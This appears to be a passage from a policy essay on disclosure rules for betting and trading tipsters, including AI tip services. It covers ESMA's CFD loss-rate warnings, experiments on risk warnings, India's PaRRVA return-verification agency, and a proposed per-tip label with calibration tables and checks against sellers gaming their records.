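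ESMA closed several loopholes in the calculation. A broker must update its figure every three months, using data from the previous 12 months. It must deduct all fees and include losses on open positions. It must leave out accounts that held no CFDs, because dormant customers would make the loss rate look lower. A broker with no CFD customers in the past year uses a standard range of 74% to 89%. That range came from studies by national regulators, which found average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per client, according to ESMA's announcement of the measures.

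Customers learn much more from the share of accounts that lose money than from the share of trades that make money. Suppose each trade has a 75% chance of making $10 and a 25% chance of losing $40. The broker could truthfully advertise that 75% of trades make money, but after 100 trades each, about 85% of its customers would have lost money overall.

A customer who lost €5 counts the same in this figure as one who lost €29,000. The figure also depends on how often people trade. Among bettors with no skill betting at odds of 1.909, about 62% would be behind after 10 bets and 85% after 500.

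Loss rates alone make it hard to compare firms. Pound Sterling Live's *Even at Major UK Brokers, Most CFD Accounts Lost Money, Report Finds* gives loss rates of about 68% at IG and CMC Markets, 76% at Plus500 and more than 81% at Swissquote. IG and CMC Markets might offer better service, or their customers might be more experienced or trade less often.

### Whether warnings change decisions

Trading results since 2018 are mixed. LeapRate's *ESMA admits* reports that a smaller share of retail accounts made a profit in August 2018, the first month of the rules, than in August 2017. In Poland, the share of retail currency traders who made a profit rose from about 40% in 2018 to 48% in the first quarter of 2019, according to Finance Magnates' *Polish Retail Traders Profitability Spikes Higher in Q1*. Neither comparison shows the warning's effect, because the limits on deposits began on the same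 day and market conditions changed.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) says its protections for CFD customers stop nearly 400,000 people a year from risking more than their original stake. It values the protection at between £267 million and £451 million, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA issues warnings to consumers and investors about contracts for differences* (2025). Those figures cover the whole package of rules and, as the FCA notes, come from the policy statement that introduced the restrictions, so they don't measure what happened afterwards.

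In *Going beyond 'capital at risk'*, Delias, Farghly and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment to test the effect of risk warnings. They showed 14,250 people a mock website with two investments. One was ordinary shares, and the other was crowdfunding or cryptocurrency. Some people saw the usual line, "Your capital is at risk", next to the riskier product. Others saw larger warnings on a red background, most of which said they could lose all their money and probably wouldn't be protected if something went wrong.

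The more informative warnings helped people understand the risks better, made the product seem riskier, and made people less likely to recommend it to a friend. But the same people then rated ordinary shares as less risky, although the information about shares hadn't changed. A strong warning on an AI tip might likewise make the bets alongside it look safer.

Short warnings in advertisements did worse. *Blackbird's alarm call or nightingale's lullaby* (Mullett, Smart and Stewart, 2018) reports ten experiments with simulated tweets and product web pages. In the last two, only one type of product suited each participant's scenario, and people who saw risk warnings in the tweets were 7% to 14% less likely to choose it. They clicked on fewer advertisements, so they probably learned less about the alternatives. Simpler wording improved understanding on the web pages but not in the tweets.

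That result may not carry over to betting. Giving up without finding a suitable product counts as a failure for a saver, but for most bettors the best choice is not to bet. A warning that deters people from clicking on a tipster's advertisement could save them money even if they learn nothing from it.

*The Effect of Risk Warning Content for Contract for Difference Products* (2018), by the same three researchers, focused on CFDs. New wording on the web page improved people's accuracy on two of three measures of understanding and made no difference on the third. None of these experiments followed people's real trading, so they can't show whether a clearer warning reduces losses.

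### India's agency for verifying returns

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) used to ban investment advisers and research analysts from mentioning past performance in their advertisements. Brokers that offered trading algorithms couldn't refer to past or expected returns either. SEBI's *Recognition and operationalization of Past Risk and Return Verification Agency (PaRRVA)* (2025) made an exception for results that an independent agency has verified.

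Advisers send each recommendation to a data centre run by a stock exchange, when they give it to clients or at the end of the day. The exchange, rather than the adviser, calculates the returns using a method set by PaRRVA, which is part of a credit rating company. PaRRVA then publishes the returns on its website.

SEBI also regulates how advisers present verified figures. If a firm advertises one trading algorithm, it must say how many it verified over the same period and give the range of their returns. A firm with 20 verified algorithms couldn't promote the one that gained 40% without revealing that it had 19 others and how badly the worst had done. Claims about individual share tips must cover every tip and can't name a particular share. Advisers can't choose flattering dates, and every claim needs a link to the full results.

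The timing rule could be a weakness. SEBI lets the reporting deadline depend on the type of recommendation, and if advisers could report a same-day trade after the market closed, they would know the result before deciding whether to report it. Verified returns can also be higher than clients' own, because clients may buy later at worse prices, and SEBI requires a disclaimer about this difference.

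PaRRVA began regular service on May 4, 2026, with Care Ratings as the agency and India's National Stock Exchange as the data centre, according to SEBI's *Operationalisation of Past Risk and Return Verification Agency ("PaRRVA")* (2026). It checks only the period after an adviser joins, as SEBI's *Ease of doing business* explains. Until May 3, 2028, advisers who enrolled in time can show clients older results that someone else has certified. After that, they can show only figures that PaRRVA has verified. SEBI's *Extension of timeline for enrolment with PaRRVA* (2026) moved the enrolment deadline from August 3 to September 3, 2026, at the industry's request.

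Few have joined the return verification platform. In October 2026, Business Standard's *Sebi nudges brokerage firms to join return verification platform* (2026) reported that about 360 advisers and analysts had enrolled, or 11% of the roughly 3,300 registered, though a director at Care Ratings called enrolment "robust". Only four large brokers had joined, and no providers of trading algorithms, the group closest to sellers of AI signals. Large brokers that give advice can pay a fixed 10 million rupees a year, and one unnamed industry participant praised everything about the platform except its cost.

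New members must send in their recommendations for 90 days before they can show verified results. That is long enough to catch a seller who invents a record but much too short to identify skill. An adviser who made 60 tips in that time, each with an even chance of success, would have about an 8% chance of getting at least 60% of them right. Among 360 such advisers, about 28 could show a verified success rate of 60% or more by luck alone.

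### Whether probabilities improve decisions or cost trust

Weather researchers have tested whether people make better choices when they see a probability. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) had participants play the manager of a road maintenance company, who had to decide whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a penalty if they iced over. Everyone saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature. Some also saw how uncertain the forecast was, and others got advice on whether to salt.

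Those who saw the uncertainty made better decisions overall than people who saw only a temperature. They salted more often when they needed to and wasted less money when they didn't. They also trusted the forecast more. When the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw the uncertainty grew less reluctant to act on them than people who saw a single temperature.

The manager's decision has a break-even rate, like a bet. If salting costs $1,000 and the penalty is $6,000, salting pays on average whenever the chance of ice is above one in six. A bettor also needs to know both the probability and the break-even rate. Someone who is told only that a team has a 54% chance of winning may back it at odds of 1.80 because it will probably win, even though that bet loses 2.8% of the stake on average.

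Bettors differ from these managers in important ways. The researchers gave participants genuine forecasts, while a tipster can make up a probability. Many people also enjoy betting and may want to bet even when the figures are unfavorable.

People seem to lose little trust in a speaker who states uncertainty in numbers. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Disclosing uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was described in words instead of given as a numerical range.

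In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found across 11 studies that people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave probabilities or ranges. This seems compatible with Price and Stone's experiments, in which both financial advisers gave probabilities and students preferred the one whose numbers were more extreme. A tipster may therefore be able to state a percentage without putting customers off, but may still lose them to a rival who states a higher one.

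### A disclosure for one tip

Suppose an AI service recommends a bet at odds of 1.909, which it thinks has a 54% chance of winning. The bookmaker offers the same odds on the other side. The service could show its customers this:

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning | 54% |
| Plausible range | 49% to 59% |
| Market's estimate | 50% |
| Break-even rate | 52.4% |
| Expected result per $100 staked | +$3 (range: -$6 to +$13) |
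| Chance of being behind after 100 equal bets, if 54% is right | 38% |
| Lowest odds worth taking | 1.86 |
| Seller's interest | $30 monthly fee from you, and $50 from the bookmaker if you open an account |

If 54% of about 380 similar past tips won, a plausible range for the underlying win rate would be 49% to 59%, provided that neither the model nor the market has changed since.

Customers need 53 winners from 100 bets to make a profit, and a bettor with a true 54% chance of winning each bet gets 52 or fewer 38% of the time. Disclosing this prepares customers for bad luck. Even after 1,000 bets, the same bettor has about a 15% chance of being behind. Good luck can also mislead customers. If their true chance of winning each bet is only 49%, they still have about a 24% chance of a profit after 100 bets.

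The market's estimate may be the most useful line in the disclosure for deciding whether to bet. Pitcan's best blend of model and market gave a standard football model no weight. A customer who more generously weights the seller's and the market's estimates equally gets a 52% chance of winning. At that rate, the bet loses 0.7% of the stake on average.

The service should therefore probably answer "no bet". A cautious service might recommend a bet only when the whole plausible range for its success rate is above the break-even rate. To recommend this one, it would need a record of about 3,700 similar tips with the same 54% success rate. It should also publish how often it advises against betting, because a service that finds an edge in almost every match is probably overestimating its chances.

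A chatbot's wording also has to match these figures, so it couldn't call a team with a 54% chance "heavy favorites".

The same format would work for other products. If a signal is to buy at 100 and sell at either 101 or 96, with trading costs of 0.1, a trader must win 82% of the time to break even, so a service that expects 80% of its signals to win should advise against the trade. A fantasy app comparing two players could show each player's range of scores and the chance that the first will outscore the second, which may be only 52%.

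### The record behind the estimate

A customer cannot check a 54% estimate without the seller's past forecasts. An independent party should therefore receive every tip before the event, as British rules already require for advertised records, and record when it arrived. The seller's results should be calculated at odds that customers could still get, for example those available ten minutes after the tip reached them.

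The record should include a calibration table, which groups past tips by their stated chance. This invented one covers 600 tips.

| Average stated chance | Tips | Winners expected | Actual winners | Normal range of luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 200 | 104 | 101 | 90 to 118 |
| 57% | 200 | 114 | 107 | 100 to 128 |
| 62% | 200 | 124 | 106 | 111 to 137 |

The first two groups are consistent with honest probabilities, but the third isn't, because the service's most confident tips won only 53% of the time, about as often as the others. A customer should treat its next 62% tip as closer to 53%. The service could still advertise that more than half its tips won, and nobody would see the problem without the table.

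The seller should also report results after fees. Suppose a customer pays $30 a month for 20 tips and stakes $20 on each at odds of 1.909. If 54% of the tips win in the long run, the bets earn an average of about $148 a year, but the subscription costs $360. The customer loses about $212 on average and has about a 78% chance of being behind at the end of the year.

A CFD-style loss rate would need some changes before tipsters could use it. CFD customers choose their own trades, so their results differ. But if a tipster's customers all get the same tips and stake the same amount, they will all finish the year ahead or all finish it behind. The loss rate would then be 0% or 100%, depending largely on luck. A figure covering several years would be more informative, and so would the median customer's profit or loss.

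Many sellers don't know what their customers stake, but they could publish the result for someone who put $20 on every tip and paid the full fee. A service that connects to customers' betting accounts, as JuiceReel does, could report their actual results.

### Warnings that people ignore

Investors often treat "your capital is at risk" as "white noise", according to the FCA's *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments*. Companies can also make warnings easy to miss. Among Britain's 14 most popular CFD apps in late 2023, only five had a risk warning in their main tabs, and 18 of the 57 warnings in the apps left out the loss rate.

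People may ignore a tip's label too, but they have less reason to, because its figures would be different for each bet and relate directly to the decision, while the standard investment warning never changes. The experiment by Delias and colleagues shows that people take in a warning when it is specific and easy to see. The label should appear next to the tip, not behind a link, with the bottom line ("no bet" or the expected result) first.

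A disclosure can also help customers who never read it. Journalists, researchers and rival sellers could compare the published records, and a regulator could use a false one as evidence.

Regulators sometimes go further than requiring disclosure. When ESMA introduced the CFD warning, it also banned the sale of binary options to ordinary customers. A binary option pays a fixed sum if a condition is met and nothing if it isn't, as a sports bet does. Spain later proposed banning advertisements for CFDs, according to RegAlert's *ESMA Opinion on Spanish CNMV Product Intervention Measures for CFDs* (2023). If customers lost as much money on labelled tips as on unlabelled ones, regulators would have a case for similar restrictions on tipsters.

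### Numbers that look more reliable than they are

A language model can produce a complete label in seconds, with a probability and a range that have no evidence behind them. Hobor and colleagues found that models' 95% ranges contained the true value less than half the time. A customer might trust "54%, range 49% to 59%" more than "a strong pick" because it looks scientific.

An official endorsement could make this worse. Mullett and colleagues found that adding the words "FCA warning" to a tweet's risk warning reduced people's understanding. Nevada dropped its plan to register tipsters partly because they might have presented registration as an endorsement. SEBI tries to prevent this with a disclaimer that verified returns don't guarantee future ones, but customers can ignore disclaimers as easily as warnings.

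The best protection is to let sellers publish their own probabilities only after they have built a sufficient record, which would take several hundred tips. Until then, a service would have to show the market's estimate and the words "no verified record". After that, it could show its own estimates with the calibration table beside them. The verifier would certify only that the record is complete, not that the forecasts are good.

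A made-up percentage is easier to expose than a claim like "strong pick", which is too vague to disprove. A few hundred results can discredit a false percentage.

### Ways to game the record

A dishonest seller could make a calibration table look better by adding mislabelled tips. In the invented record, 106 of 200 tips with a stated chance of 62% won. If the seller added 100 heavy favourites with a true chance of 80% and labelled them 62% too, about 80 would win. The group would then have about 186 winners from 300 tips, or 62%, and look well calibrated.

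Comparing each tip with the market odds would expose this trick, because those odds would imply about an 80% chance of winning for the added favourites. It would also expose a seller who looked well calibrated only because they copied the market's probabilities.

A seller could also run several services and close the ones that lose. One solution, suggested by SEBI's rule on algorithms, is for each seller to report the number and results of all its services, including closed ones. The verifier would need to know who owns each service, and could buy subscriptions anonymously to check that the tips customers receive match those in the register.

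Sellers may also rename a product to avoid the rules. Mondaq's *ESMA reminds firms of CFD product intervention obligations* explains that ESMA has warned firms that derivatives similar to CFDs are likely to fall under the same restrictions. A disclosure rule for tips would have to cover "projections", "insights" and "signals" too if they led customers to a particular bet or trade.

These checks would make cheating harder, but luck would still affect each service's record. The register should therefore show the plausible range for each service's win rate and not rank services by recent results.

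### Honest sellers and their competitors

A tipster who discloses a 38% chance of loss will struggle against one who promises 80% winners. Competition already pushes advisers to sound surer than their rivals, and a label that only some sellers used would add to that pressure. Mullett and colleagues found that products advertised with risk warnings were less attractive than the same products advertised without them. They concluded that requiring warnings in all the advertisements would prevent some firms from having an unfair advantage.

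Letting advisers choose whether to join PaRRVA limits its reach, since one with poor results has little reason to pay for verification and a good one may decide it costs too much. But SEBI's approach improves on a purely voluntary scheme, because advisers who don't join will eventually be unable to show clients any past performance. The same rule for tipsters would let honest newcomers sell tips without a verified record while stopping others from advertising invented ones.

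The rule would also have to cover probabilities and words such as "lock", or sellers would replace false track records with false forecasts. It should apply to anyone who charges for tips or earns money by sending customers to a bookmaker or broker, but not to friends who share their picks for free.

Compulsory disclosure also has drawbacks. In the experiments by Mullett and colleagues, people who saw warnings on every advertisement looked at fewer products than people who saw none, which could weaken competition between honest sellers. Verification fees would burden small services most, so the fee should rise with a seller's revenue. Most of the checking can be automated because sports results and odds are public.

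Some sellers would avoid the rules. According to the FCA, some CFD firms persuade ordinary customers to register as professional investors, and others send them to related companies in countries with weaker protection. A tipster can move abroad even more easily because the business may consist of a website and a language model.

Companies that tipsters depend on could help enforce disclosure. Bookmakers could refuse to pay affiliates that don't publish a verified record, and app stores could require a link to the record before listing a paid service. Neither measure would reach a tipster who sells subscriptions through a private messaging group and takes payment in cryptocurrency.
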